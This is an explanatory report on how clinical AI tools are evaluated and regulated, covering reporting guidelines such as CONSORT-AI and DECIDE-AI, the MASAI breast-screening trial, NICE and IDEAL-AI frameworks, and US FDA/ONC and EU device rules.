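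*Artificial Intelligence for Radiographic Diagnosis of Peri-Implantitis*, a July 2026 review of AI for detecting inflammation around dental implants, found higher compliance with CLAIM, averaging 73.3% with no study below 67.5%. Yet none of the studies had done external validation, registered its plans or made its protocol available, and only one justified its sample size. The three reviews cover different diseases and scored the checklist differently, so the rise from about half to nearly three-quarters is weak evidence of a general improvement.

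There is less evidence on the use of the newer documents. A standard way of scoring papers against TRIPOD+AI appeared only in December 2025, in *Adherence to TRIPOD+AI guideline* (2025). For STARD-AI, one example is *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist*, a form completed by a team that had tested a diagnostic tool that appears to analyse sound. The team filled in 39 of the 48 entries. The nine blanks include the intended sample size, the analysis of errors and bias, adverse events and study registration. Some of the missing information, such as funding, may be elsewhere in the manuscript. Even so, an editor could quickly see from the form what to ask about.

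### Complete reporting and sound methods

A paper can follow a reporting guideline fully and still describe a bad study. For example, a team that tests a sepsis model on 40 septic patients from its own hospital can satisfy TRIPOD+AI by reporting the sample size, explaining how it arrived at that number and discussing the limitation. Collins and colleagues state that TRIPOD+AI does not prescribe how to develop or test a model, and they refer readers who want to judge quality to PROBAST and its successor.

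The dental review used CLAIM, a reporting checklist, to appraise methodological quality. A reader who saw only the 73.3% figure could take it as a fairly good score for studies that had never tested their models on external patient data.

The main argument for reporting guidelines is that readers cannot judge methods that a paper leaves out. *Machine Learning Prediction Models for Preeclampsia*, a review of models for a dangerous complication of pregnancy, shows the problem. It rated studies with the older PROBAST, partly to allow comparison with earlier reviews. The reviewers also expected that a full assessment with the new AI version would mostly record missing information, because many of the studies had not reported calibration, safeguards against leakage or how they chose their thresholds.

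Checklists may also slightly improve how researchers conduct their studies, since having to report that they did not prepare a protocol gives them a reason to prepare one. The compliance studies can't confirm this because they score only what authors wrote.

This defence is convincing only if someone does the appraisal, and PROBAST+AI leaves much to the assessor's judgement. One unfavourable answer does not automatically lead to a poor rating. An assessor may even change a rating from high risk of bias to low for a model without external validation, if the team developed it on a large dataset, validated it internally and did well on the other three parts. A hospital should therefore read the reasons for a rating as well as the rating itself.

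A model can perform poorly in a test with a low risk of bias. A well-conducted test that finds a c statistic of 0.63 should be rated at low risk of bias, even though the right response may be to switch the alert off. Neither PROBAST+AI nor the other four documents set a minimum performance, so someone still has to decide in the hazard analysis how many missed cases and false alarms are acceptable.

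### Stages covered

| Document | Who uses it | Stages covered | Main omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRIPOD+AI | Authors of prediction studies | 2 and 3, with the intended use from 1 | Any judgement of quality |
| STARD-AI | Authors of diagnostic accuracy studies | 3, and part of 4 if the study is prospective | Whether patients fare better |
| CLAIM | Authors of imaging studies | 2 and 3 | How clinicians use the output |
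| PROBAST+AI | Reviewers, buyers, regulators and developers | 2 and 3 | A minimum level of performance |
| FUTURE-AI | Developers and the organisations that deploy their tools | 1 to 7, with only a general duty to comply for 5 | Thresholds and specific methods |

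## Live studies and randomised trials

Live studies, in which clinicians see the output and it can change a patient's care, are needed to show whether staff act on an alert and whether patients benefit. Tests on past records cannot show either. Three reporting guidelines cover live studies: DECIDE-AI for small early studies, SPIRIT-AI for the protocols of randomised trials, and CONSORT-AI for the trial reports. The UK's NICE framework and a new scheme called IDEAL-AI deal with how much evidence a product needs before it is used more widely.

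### DECIDE-AI

*Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems* (Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues, 2022) presents DECIDE-AI, which applies to AI systems that support a human decision. Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues compare its place in development to that of phase 1 and 2 drug trials. Its four concerns are usefulness at small scale, safety, human factors (how people and the system affect each other's performance), and preparation for a larger trial. It has 17 items specific to AI and 10 general ones, which 151 experts from 18 countries helped choose.

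The guideline treats users as study participants, alongside patients, because the same alert may work well for an experienced nurse and badly for a new one. Researchers might record, for example, why staff departed from the system's recommendation. One item covers learning curves, which plot users' performance against their experience. If nurses act on 60% of correct alerts in the first week and 85% by the sixth, a trial that counts from week one would understate how well the alert works once staff are used to it.

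A team may change the system during an early study if it does so safely and reports the changes, but unplanned changes during a later comparative trial would make the result hard to interpret. A comparison group is optional in an early study because small studies rarely have enough patients to detect a difference in outcomes.

The experts left out users' trust and the interpretability of outputs because there is no accepted way to measure either. They also dropped two items on health economics, which many considered a separate kind of evaluation. A hospital may therefore need to look elsewhere for evidence on whether the alert is worth its cost.

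A study can report every DECIDE-AI item and still be poor, and the same is true of TRIPOD+AI. For example, a team that never examined learning curves can satisfy the item on them by saying so and giving a reason. Vasey and colleagues warn against treating adherence to DECIDE-AI as a sign of quality, but *Artificial intelligence-driven decision support for patients with acute respiratory failure* used it to assess the quality of six studies.

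### SPIRIT-AI and CONSORT-AI

In a randomised trial, researchers assign the system to patients, clinicians or wards at random. The groups should then be similar in other respects, so researchers can attribute a difference in outcomes to the system. SPIRIT-AI adds 15 items to the general checklist for trial protocols, according to *Guidelines for clinical trial protocols for interventions involving artificial intelligence*. CONSORT-AI adds 14 items to the checklist for trial reports. The same project produced both in 2020. *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence* (Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues, 2020) gives the reasons for each CONSORT-AI item.

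The table below lists the 14 items. Its last two columns show how often trial reports met them in two reviews. *Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions with the CONSORT-AI* (Martindale, Llewellyn and colleagues, 2024) covers 65 trials of many kinds of AI, and *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI* (Ko, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) covers 74 reports.

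| Item | What authors must report | Reason | Martindale | Ko |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a,b (i) | That the trial involves AI, and the type of model | Readers can find the trial | 89% | 86% |
| 1a,b (ii) | Intended use, in the title or abstract | The use may change later | 100% | 99% |
| 2a (i) | Users and place in the clinical pathway | The same software could replace, assist or check a clinician | 98% | 80% |
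| 4a (i) | Which patients could take part | Keeps this separate from the rules for data | 98% | 89% |
| 4a (ii) | Which input data were acceptable | An eligible patient may have an unusable scan | 74% | 4% |
| 4b | How each site installed or adapted the system | Performance can change in a new setting | 98% | 28% |
| 5 (i) | Software version | Earlier evidence may concern a different version | 20% | 23% |
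| 5 (ii) | How the team acquired and selected inputs | Performance depends on them | 97% | 12% |
| 5 (iii) | Handling of poor or missing inputs | They can impair performance and alter a patient's care | 63% | 0% |
| 5 (iv) | Who handled inputs, and with what skill | Separates users' errors from the software's | 97% | 34% |
| 5 (v) | The output | An alarm and a probability lead to different actions | 100% | 95% |
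| 5 (vi) | How the output affected decisions | Outcomes depend on what people do with it | 100% | 51% |
| 19 | Analysis of errors, or why there was none | Errors can be hard to foresee and can spread at scale | 77% | 36% |
| 25 | Access to the system or its code | Others may want to examine or reuse it | 42% | 42% |

The items on poor inputs matter because excluding those inputs can make a product look more accurate than it is. Suppose 100 patients in a trial have cancer and the image-reading software rejects 20 of their scans as unreadable. If it finds 76 of the other 80 cancers, the reported sensitivity could be 95%, although the software found only 76% of all the cancers. Item 5 (iii) first received 77% of the votes, below the 80% threshold for inclusion, and then 97% after the group reworded it.

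CONSORT-AI does not cover systems that keep learning during use. The group discussed them at length in 2020 but decided that healthcare had no tangible examples yet.

Moher, Boutron and colleagues state in *Improving the completeness and transparency of protocols and reports of randomized trials* that SPIRIT 2025 and CONSORT 2025 supersede all earlier versions of the general checklists, and that the organisers plan to work with the developers of extensions to update those extensions. No revised SPIRIT-AI or CONSORT-AI seems to have appeared by late 2026. Authors therefore have to combine a 2025 checklist with a 2020 extension whose item numbers no longer match. For instance, item 5 in CONSORT-AI expands on the description of the intervention, while item 5 in CONSORT 2025 is about funding and conflicts of interest.

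### How fully trial reports follow CONSORT-AI

The two reviews give very different impressions, partly because they scored reports differently. Martindale and colleagues counted an item as met if the answer was "yes" or "not applicable". Ko and colleagues split each item into questions and counted it as met only if the report satisfied every question that applied. When they averaged the share of questions satisfied, the score rose from 34% to 69% for human handling of inputs and from 12% to 46% for acquiring and selecting inputs. The score for poor or missing inputs was still among the lowest, at 5%.

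Martindale and colleagues, several of whom had helped to write CONSORT-AI, found that the 65 reports met a median of 90% of the checklist items, including the 37 general ones. Only 10 of the reports mentioned using CONSORT-AI, and only 3 of the 52 journals recommended or required it.

Both reviews found that about four in five reports did not fully identify the software version. This is a particular problem for generative AI because a company can replace a model soon after a trial. In the later review, 45 of the 74 reports used models from OpenAI's GPT family. Only 27% gave the system prompt, the standing instructions that shape a model's replies, though CONSORT-AI has no item for it.

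Some of the scores are low because the checklist fits these products badly. A radiology department can set a minimum resolution for scans, but a patient talking to a chatbot composes the input during the trial. Ko and colleagues therefore want revised items as well as better compliance. They also found that all 23 reports on systems for clinicians explained how the output affected decisions, compared with 6 of 38 on systems for patients and the public. This gap matters for products like Dora because their users may have no clinician present to correct a misunderstanding.

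*Reporting Quality of AI Intervention in Randomized Controlled Trials in Primary Care* examined 19 trial reports and 21 protocols. Both often lacked details of input data, error analysis and access to the code, so some omissions start at the protocol stage, before any patient enrols.

### A trial in breast screening

The Swedish MASAI trial is one of the largest randomised trials of clinical AI, and *The Lancet* published its main results in January 2026. Two radiologists normally read each screening mammogram in Sweden. In the AI group, software called Transpara scored each examination from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas on high-risk images.

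The primary outcome was interval cancer, meaning cancer diagnosed between screening rounds. The team aimed to show that AI-supported reading was no more than 20% worse than standard reading.

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
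| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

The ratio of the interval cancer rates was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial met its target because the upper end of the interval was below 1.20. The interval includes 1, so the trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers. AI did reduce the number of readings by radiologists by 44%.

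MASAI meets several of the CONSORT-AI items that other trials often miss. Its reports name the software version (1.7.0), describe the outputs and explain how each score changed the reading. They also compare the types of interval cancer in the two groups, which helps with the item on errors because interval cancers include those that screening missed. The trial tested one product in one region of Sweden, and it did not measure deaths. Some of the extra cancers found at screening might never have harmed the women who had them.

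### The evidence behind products on sale

Few products have been tested in a trial like MASAI. Kicky van Leeuwen and colleagues in the Netherlands surveyed 100 radiology AI products with a CE mark, which allows sale in the EU, and reported in 2021 that 64 had no peer-reviewed evidence of efficacy. Only 18 had evidence of a possible clinical impact, rather than just technical performance or accuracy. A repeat survey, published in 2025, found peer-reviewed evidence for 114 of 173 products (66%), up from 36%.

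This is an improvement, but a product counts as having evidence even if its only paper is a test on stored scans. The surveys also covered only radiology, where large image archives make such tests comparatively easy, so products in other fields may be less likely to have evidence.

### NICE's evidence standards framework

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the NHS on which treatments and technologies are effective and good value. Its *Evidence standards framework for digital health technologies* is for companies and the people who decide whether to buy or fund their products. NICE wrote the first version in 2018 and began a wider update in 2021, partly to include algorithms that continually change. It published the update in August 2022, according to HTN's *NICE updates evidence standards framework to include AI and data-driven tech* (2022). In May 2026,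 NICE was still directing developers to the framework on its *Digital health* page.

The framework has three tiers:

- Tier A is for systems that save money or staff time without directly affecting patients' health, such as software that plans rotas.
- Tier B is for products that help people communicate or look after their own health, such as a symptom diary.
- Tier C is for products that diagnose, treat or guide care. An image reader and a deterioration alert both belong here.

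For products in every tier, companies must describe the expected benefits and show that these can be achieved in practice. For tier C products, they must also provide studies of effectiveness, and a comparison with current care is more persuasive than an accuracy figure alone. The tiers differ from the legal risk classes, so a product in a low risk class could still need tier C evidence.

NICE also has a smaller set of standards for products that enter use while their makers are still collecting evidence. It similarly distinguishes "early use" from "routine use" in its own assessments (Unwin, Njoroge and colleagues, *NICE EVALUATIONS OF AI AND DIGITAL TECHNOLOGIES*). For example, NICE conditionally endorsed eight digital products for asthma and gave their sponsors three years to produce enough evidence for a full endorsement (McCarty, 2026, *NICE offers conditional endorsement for eight apps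 for asthma*). Patients get access sooner, but some may spend three years using a product that turns out not to help.

### IDEAL-AI

Surgeons have long had a similar problem, because they refine new operations while still learning to perform them. Their IDEAL framework divides their evaluation of these operations into stages. The Canadian paper *From scanner to scalpel* (Saini, Jassar and colleagues, 2026) adapts the framework to AI and applies it to software that outlines a glioma, a type of brain tumour, to help a surgeon plan its removal.

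| IDEAL-AI stage | Work on the glioma tool | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Idea | Define the use, unacceptable errors and thresholds; test the concept on a computer | The concept works, and the team has published failures |
| Development | Test on past scans, then run silently if feasible | The tool meets preset technical and safety thresholds |
| Exploration | Use it live at more and more sites; record corrections, workload and harm | It is safe, workable and stable across sites and patient groups |
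| Assessment | Compare a fixed version with standard planning, at random if feasible | Patients or services benefit without unacceptable harm or inequity |
| Long-term study | Monitor errors, drift and outcomes | Each major update returns to a suitable earlier stage |

Studies of these tools often report the Dice coefficient, which measures how far two outlines overlap:

Dice = (2 × shared volume) ÷ (volume of outline 1 + volume of outline 2)

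If the software and an expert each outline 10 ml of tissue and agree on 9 ml, the overlap score is 0.9. The score is the same whether the disputed tissue is harmless to remove or controls speech. IDEAL-AI therefore requires the team to define dangerous errors in advance and later measure outcomes such as new neurological damage.

IDEAL-AI does not assign a number of patients to each stage. A developer may have trained a model on millions of old records without any evidence from live use, so the size of a dataset is a poor guide to how far the evaluation has progressed. Saini and colleagues leave the numerical thresholds to each team, which makes the scheme flexible but also lets a team set thresholds that are too easy to meet. The glioma plan is an illustration, and nobody has yet shown that following IDEAL-AI leads to better products.

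### Are trials too slow?

Fosset, Pensier and colleagues (2026) argue in *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* that traditional trials are poorly suited to AI. A trial usually takes at least a year, and the model may be out of date by then. Medical definitions can also change, as the definition of sepsis did in 2016. Successful alerts alter the data used to retrain the model. If early treatment saves high-risk patients, the new version may rate similar patients as low risk. Results from one hospital also may not apply at another.

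MASAI supports the complaint that trials take too long, since its main results appeared almost five years after the first women enrolled. Part of the delay was unavoidable because the team had to wait for interval cancers to appear, but it published early figures on cancer detection in 2023.

One of Fosset and colleagues' examples of declining performance, the Epic Sepsis Model, is weaker. They write that the model identified only 7% of sepsis cases, but the Michigan study found a sensitivity of 33%. The 7% figure counted only the flagged sepsis patients who had not received antibiotics promptly. The study also covered a single period, so it could not show a decline.

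Trials take a long time partly because they need many patients. Suppose 15% of septic patients die and researchers want to detect a fall to 13%, with the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. The number needed in each group is approximately:

n = 7.85 × [0.15 × 0.85 + 0.13 × 0.87] ÷ (0.15 − 0.13)² ≈ 4,700

Randomising whole wards could double the number of septic patients the trial needs, to about 19,000, because patients on the same ward tend to have similar outcomes. Michigan Medicine had 2,552 septic stays in the study period of just under 11 months, so recruiting 19,000 patients there alone would take more than six years. Eight health systems of that size could recruit them in under a year.

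The usual alternative is to put the product into use and monitor it, but monitoring has no comparison group. If deaths fall after a hospital switches on an alert, the cause might be the alert, a new sepsis protocol or a milder winter. Fosset and colleagues accept this, and would keep randomisation but use more adaptable designs, with rules for when a warning from monitoring should lead to a new trial. They therefore disagree with defenders of trials less than it first appears.

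Updates remain a difficulty. Ardic and Dinc (2026) note in *AI-enabled cardiovascular devices* that evidence about a locked model is easier to interpret, but that the model may need updates to stay accurate. A change control plan can specify in advance which updates the manufacturer may make and how it will test them.

A sensible compromise is to re-test accuracy on stored data after each significant update, and to run a new trial when the update changes what people do. MASAI tested both version 1.7.0 of a product and a way of dividing work between the software and radiologists. Much of that evidence should still apply to a later version that ranks mammograms at least as well, but a hospital would need new evidence if it let the software clear low-risk mammograms with no radiologist. Readers can judge whether a trial's evidence applies to a later version only if the report identifies the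 version tested.

Researchers can also run trials quickly. Ko and colleagues found 2 reports of generative AI trials from 2023, 8 from 2024, 39 from 2025 and 25 from roughly the first three months of 2026. Many were small, with a median of 100 participants, and 17 of the 74 reports used written cases or standardised scenarios instead of real patient encounters. There are few large trials of these products that measure patients' health.

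### Stages covered

| Document | Who uses it | Stages covered | Main omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| DECIDE-AI | Authors of early live studies | 4 | Trust, interpretability and cost |
| SPIRIT-AI | Authors of trial protocols | 4, with the intended use from 1 | Any judgement of the trial's quality |
| CONSORT-AI | Authors of trial reports | 4, with the intended use from 1 | Systems that keep learning, and details specific to generative AI |
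| NICE's framework | Companies, buyers and funders | 1, 4, 6 and 7 | Permission to sell |
| IDEAL-AI | Developers, researchers and hospitals | 1 to 4, 6 and 7 | Numerical thresholds |

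## Evidence required for sale in the United States

US law does not require a live study for most AI devices. The evidence FDA asks for depends on the device's risk class, from I (lowest) to III (highest), and on whether a similar device is already on sale. Most class I devices need no review.

### The three routes

Most class II devices go through the 510(k) process. The maker picks a predicate, which is a device already legally on the market, and argues that its product is "substantially equivalent". Both must have the same intended use. If the technology differs, the differences must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness, and the maker must supply data showing that the new product is at least as safe and effective as the predicate. FDA's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) confirms that an AI device can be substantially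 equivalent to a non-AI device if it meets these conditions.

The De Novo route is for a low- or moderate-risk device with no suitable predicate. The maker must show directly that the device is safe and effective. If FDA agrees, it writes rules for the new type of device, and later products can use the first one as their predicate. The company Prenosis took this route with Sepsis ImmunoScore, which in April 2024 became the first AI tool for diagnosing sepsis authorised by FDA.

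Premarket approval is for class III devices, whose failure could do the most harm. The maker must show that the device is safe and effective in its own right, usually with clinical trials. Very few AI devices have needed premarket approval, and about 97% of those on FDA's list were cleared through 510(k).

### Why equivalence rarely needs a trial

A 510(k) submission must show that a device is substantially equivalent to one already legally marketed, called the predicate, and manufacturers can often show this with stored data. In 2018 Viz.ai obtained a De Novo authorisation for ContaCT, which analyses brain scans for a suspected blocked artery and alerts a stroke specialist. The company's main evidence was a retrospective study of 300 scans that compared the software with two neuroradiologists. A company that later made similar software could name ContaCT as its predicate and test its own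 product on stored scans, and neither company had to show that patients recovered better.

FDA got stronger evidence for IDx-DR, which it authorised the same year to detect diabetic eye disease without a specialist reading the images. The maker tested IDx-DR prospectively on 900 patients at 10 primary care sites. The difference in evidence seems reasonable, since no specialist is there to catch IDx-DR's errors.

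There is a decent case for not requiring trials of later products, but only if someone has shown that the first product helps patients. If a new alert finds the same blocked arteries on the same scans just as quickly as the first, a trial of it would be expensive and probably reveal little. However, De Novo does not always require evidence that the first product helps patients.

Performance can also decline when each new product is compared only with the one before it. Suppose a predicate has a sensitivity of 90%, and FDA accepts each successor whose sensitivity is within 3 percentage points of the previous product's. The fourth successor could then have a sensitivity of only 78%. FDA can guard against this by setting a minimum for the device type or by comparing new products with the original.

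### What the public summaries disclose

FDA's list of AI-enabled devices had 1,247 entries in July 2025, about three-quarters of them in radiology. The list is incomplete because FDA finds the devices mainly by searching authorisation documents for AI-related terms. Each entry is an authorisation, so one product can appear several times as its maker updates it.

FDA publishes a summary of the evidence for most of these devices. Eric Wu and colleagues read the summaries for 130 devices from 2015 to 2020 and reported in *Nature Medicine* in 2021 that 126 had only retrospective tests. The study found that 93 devices had no publicly reported testing at more than one site, and only 17 summaries mentioned performance in demographic subgroups.

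Later counts cover more devices but are not much more encouraging. In 2024 Sammy Chouffani El Fassi and colleagues found no published clinical validation data for 226 of 521 devices (43%), and they found randomised trials for 22. Vijaytha Muralidharan and colleagues found that 3.6% of 692 summaries reported study participants' race or ethnicity. In a 2025 analysis of 903 devices, Daniel Windecker and colleagues found that 56% of summaries reported a clinical performance study, while 24% stated that no such study had been done. Fewer than a third of the reported studies gave results by sex.

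These figures cover only the public summaries. A maker's full submission is confidential and much longer, so FDA's reviewers may have seen subgroup results that are missing from the summaries. A hospital choosing between products can't see any such results.

### The 2025 draft guidance

FDA's draft guidance from January 2025 applies to all three routes and would improve both the submissions and the summaries. Under its recommendations, the maker of an image reader would state that the device uses AI and describe its inputs and outputs, its users, and how much it does without human involvement. The section on data management covers how the team collected, cleaned and labelled its scans, how it kept test patients separate from those used in development, and how closely the test patients resemble the people the product is for. Other sections cover risk assessment and cybersecurity.

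FDA wants performance results with confidence intervals for the whole test set and for subgroups such as age, sex and ethnicity. Where a clinician works with the output, it also wants evidence of how well the clinician and the device perform together. Precise subgroup results can require a much larger test set. Suppose an AI reader finds 180 of 200 cancers in a test set, for a sensitivity of 90% (95% confidence interval 85 to 94). If 20 of those cancers were in women under 50 and the reader found 17, its sensitivity for them is 85%, with an interval from 62% to 97%. That interval is too wide to show much about how well the reader works in that group. Narrowing it to about 5 points either side would take roughly 200 cancers in women under 50.

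The labelling section would give users much of what the public summaries now lack, including the data behind the model, its measured performance and its known limits. FDA supplies an example model card, which is a short standard summary of these facts, and a sample 510(k) summary that contains one. The draft also describes a monitoring plan for detecting changes in performance after release and telling users about them. This is the weakest part of the document because FDA lets most makers decide whether to have such a plan. Separate guidance covers change control plans.

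FDA has not yet issued the final guidance. It marks the draft "not for implementation", and even the final version would contain only non-binding recommendations. FDA published its guidance priorities for fiscal 2027 on 1 October 2026, and finalising this draft is among the top ones (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). The list also includes a first draft of guidance on generative AI. FDA took comments on the list until 30 November.

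### Decision support outside device law

Software that the law does not count as a device needs none of this evidence. FDA's current guidance on which software counts as a device dates from 29 January 2026, when it replaced the 6 January version to make a minor correction. The guidance explains the four legal tests. The first rules out software that analyses a medical image, or a signal or pattern such as a heart trace. The second requires the software to work with medical information that clinicians use in a patient's care, such as a diagnosis or a lab result. The third requires it to give recommendations to a health professional without replacing or directing that person's judgement. The fourth requires that the professional be able to review the basis for those recommendations.

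Whether software passes the first two tests can depend on how often someone takes a measurement. One blood glucose result is medical information, but a stream of readings from a continuous monitor is a pattern. Software for patients and caregivers fails the third test, so a US version of Dora would probably be a device if it advised patients on their care.

The main change in January 2026 was a concession on the third test. FDA used to object to software that offered a single recommendation. It now uses "enforcement discretion" if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software passes the other tests, which means that it does not intend to enforce the device rules. Covington notes that critics of the 2022 version, including the chairman of the Senate health committee, had argued that some of FDA's conditions had no basis in the statute. These examples come from the guidance:

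| Software | FDA's position | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Lists treatments for kidney failure from practice guidelines and shows how the patient fits them | Not a device | The clinician has the time and information to check |
| Predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Enforcement discretion | One output, with no urgent decision |
| Predicts the same events in the next 24 hours | Device | The decision is urgent |
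| Drafts a summary and recommendation from a radiologist's findings | Enforcement discretion | The radiologist has already read the image |
| Does the same, but analyses the image itself | Device | Image analysis |
| Detects possible sepsis and alerts staff | Device | A specific diagnostic output and an urgent decision |

The sepsis alert is therefore a device, even if its maker explains the score well. FDA reasons that people rely more on automated suggestions when they are in a hurry, and a nurse facing possible sepsis has no time to examine how the software reached its answer. However, a product's legal status does not guarantee that anyone has reviewed it. Epic's sepsis model spread to hundreds of hospitals years before FDA authorised any AI tool for diagnosing sepsis.

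Whether less urgent software counts as a device can depend on what its maker discloses. FDA gives the example of a tool that uses the written mammogram report to suggest follow-up. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 sites, and its users have time to think. FDA still considers it a device because the maker does not adequately disclose the inputs, the independence of the test data or the variables that drove each recommendation. A tool with the same code and a fuller explanation could fall outside device law. This gives makers a useful incentive to explain their products, but each maker applies the criteria to its own product first, and no regulator checks the explanation before sale.

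### The federal disclosure rule

Another federal body, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), has required disclosure about predictive tools whether or not they are devices. ONC certifies electronic record software. Certification is voluntary for developers, but hospitals rely on it to take part in Medicare's interoperability programmes. Since January 2025, developers of certified software that supplies a predictive tool have had to give users 31 "source attributes", according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). These cover who built and paid for the tool, its intended patients, known risks, training data, validation performance and maintenance plans. Developers also had to apply risk management to these tools.

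The rule set no minimum performance. It would still have been useful for a model like Epic's, because before turning on the alert, a hospital could have seen whether anyone outside the company had tested the model.

Both duties end on 28 December 2026, when a rule known as HTI-5 takes effect, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a report to Congress from GAO, its audit office. In *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, ONC first proposed to remove 34 of its 60 certification criteria. The final rule of October 2026 removes only 14 and revises seven, according to *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026). ONC withdrew most of the other proposed removals, but it removed the AI disclosure requirements completely.

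ONC's reasons were that clinicians rarely opened the model cards while treating patients, that compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule. A large majority of the public comments opposed the removal. Some pointed out that the actual readers are a hospital's governance, purchasing and safety teams, which seems right, since a clinician on a night shift is unlikely to compare validation studies. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the government expects savings with a net present value of $1.55 billion, but this figure covers the whole rule and is a poor guide to what the model cards cost.

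Leaving safety to FDA works, at least in principle, for a sepsis alert but not for the kidney treatment tool, which FDA does not review. Nonalgorithmic argues that only the nondiscrimination rule now remains for such tools. This slightly overstates the problem, because a developer that wants to pass FDA's fourth test still has a reason to describe its tool's inputs, data and validation results. But the test gives the developer no reason to disclose who funded the tool or how it will maintain the tool. The nondiscrimination rule applies to the hospital, which may now have to negotiate for the information it needs to comply. Nonalgorithmic advises writing the 31 attributes into the purchase contract, though a small hospital may not have the bargaining power to insist on this.

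### Gottlieb's proposal for academic hospitals

Some hospitals build their own AI models, which are a poor fit for rules that assume a separate maker and customer. Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner now at the American Enterprise Institute, argued in *JAMA Health Forum* in 2026 that Congress should create a specific framework for AI models that academic medical centres develop and use. He would neither regulate these models as commercial devices nor leave them unregulated, according to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*.

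There are good practical reasons for a middle course. A team that trains a deterioration alert on its own hospital's records has no product to sell, and it may want to retrain the model every few months. It can also test the alert on the patients who will depend on it, which an outside company usually can't do before a sale. Requiring a full FDA submission might lead the hospital to abandon the project or buy a product that fits its patients less well.

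The US already has a comparable arrangement for laboratory tests. Hospital laboratories have long run tests of their own design under rules that govern the laboratory, mostly without FDA review of each test. In 2024 FDA issued a rule to regulate those tests as medical devices, but a federal court in Texas struck it down in March 2025. The precedent shows that a separate regime can last, but it gives less assurance about quality, because the laboratory rules mainly concern whether a test measures accurately, and an accurate test does not necessarily help patients.

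One objection is that a missed case of sepsis harms the patient equally whoever wrote the software. Under a lighter regime, the same institution could also build the model, judge it and take credit for it, a conflict of interest that outside review exists to control. The boundary would be hard to maintain because academic centres run community hospitals with different patients and license successful models to companies. A company selling an equivalent alert could also reasonably object to facing a stricter test.

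RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, found support for the proposal among the three experts it spoke to, too small a group to show much about opinion in the field. The proposal seems most defensible for a model that is used only in the hospital that built it, is validated there, and is reviewed by someone outside the development team. If the model moves to another hospital, the main argument for treating it differently no longer applies.

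### Stages covered

| Route or document | Who does the work | Stages covered | Main omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | Maker | 5, with evidence mostly from 3 | Whether patients fare better |
| De Novo | Maker | 5, with evidence from 3 and often 4 | Performance at a particular hospital |
| Premarket approval | Maker | 5, with evidence from 2 to 4 | Performance at a particular hospital |
| FDA's 2025 draft guidance | Maker | 1 to 5 and 7, with user information for 6 | Binding force |
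| FDA's decision-support guidance | Maker | 1, and whether 5 applies | A check on the maker's own classification |
| Federal disclosure rule, until 28 December 2026 | Developer of certified record software | 6 and 7, with facts from 1 to 3 | A minimum level of performance |

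## Evidence required for sale in the EU, the UK and other countries

An AI device cleared by the FDA must be assessed again under EU law before it can be sold in the EU. The maker compiles the evidence and, for any device above the lowest risk class, pays an outside organisation called a notified body to examine it. No central agency reviews the product. From August 2028, most new AI devices will also have to comply with the EU's general law on AI.

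### How the EU classifies software

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), usually called the Medical Device Regulation, has applied since May 2021. Its Rule 11 sorts software by the harm that could follow from a decision based on it:

- Software that provides information for diagnosis or treatment decisions is in class IIa.
- It moves to class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in health or lead to surgery, and to class III if they could cause death or irreversible harm.
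- Software that monitors physiological processes is in class IIa, or class IIb if it monitors vital signs whose changes could put the patient in immediate danger.
- All other software is in class I.

Read literally, Rule 11 could put a great deal of software in class III, since a wrong decision about almost any serious disease can kill. The Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), a committee of national regulators, softened this in its guidance MDCG 2019-11 with a grid that also considers how much the decision depends on the software:

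| Patient's situation | Software treats or diagnoses | Software drives clinical management | Software informs clinical management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | III | IIb | IIa |
| Serious | IIb | IIa | IIa |
| Neither | IIa | IIa | IIa |

A sepsis alert that prompts a nurse to examine the patient would probably be in class IIb. If its maker claimed that it diagnoses sepsis, it could be in class III. The grid has no class I cell, so software that informs any decision about diagnosis or treatment needs assessment by a notified body. Dora, which was in class I in the UK in 2023, would probably be in class IIa in the EU because its output helps decide who sees an ophthalmologist.

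### Clinical evaluation

Every device needs a clinical evaluation, whatever its class. The maker plans it, gathers the existing clinical data, appraises their quality, fills any gaps with new studies and writes a report. MDCG's 2020 guidance for software divides the evidence into three parts, which for a sepsis alert would be:

1. **Valid clinical association.** The vital signs and blood results that the model uses really are related to sepsis. Published research may be enough to show this.
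2. **Technical performance.** The software reliably turns those inputs into the intended score.
3. **Clinical performance.** The score identifies septic patients well enough among the patients and users the product is for.

The manufacturer decides how much clinical evidence the product needs and must justify that decision. Class III devices normally need a clinical investigation, which is a study in people. For lower classes, a well-justified test on stored data can supply most of the third part of the evidence.

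A maker can also use evidence from an equivalent device, but this is much harder than naming a predicate in the United States. The two products must match closely in their technical and clinical characteristics, including their algorithms, and the maker needs sufficient access to the other product's data, which competitors have little reason to share.

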